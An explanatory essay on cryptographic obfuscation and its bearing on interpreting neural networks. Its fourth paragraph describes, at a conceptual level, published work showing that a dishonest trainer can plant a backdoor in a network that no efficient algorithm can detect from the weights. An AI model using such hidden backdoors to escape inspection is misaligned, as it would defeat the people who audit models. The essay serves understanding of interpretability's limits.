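- *Program A* returns 1 if the input equals a stored password.
- *Program B* returns 1 if a scrambled version of the input equals a stored value.

If the scrambling never turns two inputs into the same value, the programs are equivalent. Anyone can read the password in A, but getting it from B requires undoing the scrambling, and cryptographers design such functions so that no efficient method can do this. The Jane Street puzzle had this form, and the solver needed a list of words to guess from. A reader can understand every line of B and still be unable to tell which password it accepts.

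Indistinguishability obfuscation can hide more. It turns any program into an equivalent one, and if two equivalent programs have the same length, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them was obfuscated. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to do this, assuming that several well-studied problems are hard, including solving linear equations with random errors.

Suppose we pad A to the length of B and obfuscate both. If a tool could recover the password from the obfuscated A, it would also have to work on the obfuscated B, because otherwise we could tell the two apart by checking whether the tool succeeded. Anyone could then get the password from B by obfuscating B and applying the tool. By the same reasoning, a tool can recover a readable program from an obfuscated one only if someone could find that readable program from every equivalent program of the same length.

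This doesn't make every function unreadable. Converting programs to a canonical form would be perfect obfuscation in this sense, because all equivalent programs would become the same program, but that program could still be simple. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no general method can achieve a stronger kind of obfuscation, which would reveal nothing beyond a program's inputs and outputs.

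ReLU networks can simulate Boolean circuits of similar size, so there are networks whose workings are hidden in this way. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described how a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor in a certain type of network. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm could detect it, even with access to all the weights.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like this by accident. Obfuscated programs depend on secret random keys and exact calculations, while training makes many small adjustments to weights that tolerate some noise. Training also can't learn a pseudorandom function from examples, since by definition no efficient method can. But trained networks may still be hard to read, because a network can learn an easy function in a tangled way, and no theorem guarantees that a readable version is then easy to find.

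Memorised facts limit how short an equivalent program can be, and this limit doesn't depend on cryptography. If a network can recite the ten-digit phone numbers of a million people, and the digits are random, any equivalent program needs at least 33 million bits to store them. Rewriting could turn the weights into a clearly labelled list of names and numbers, but it couldn't store the numbers in fewer bits than that.
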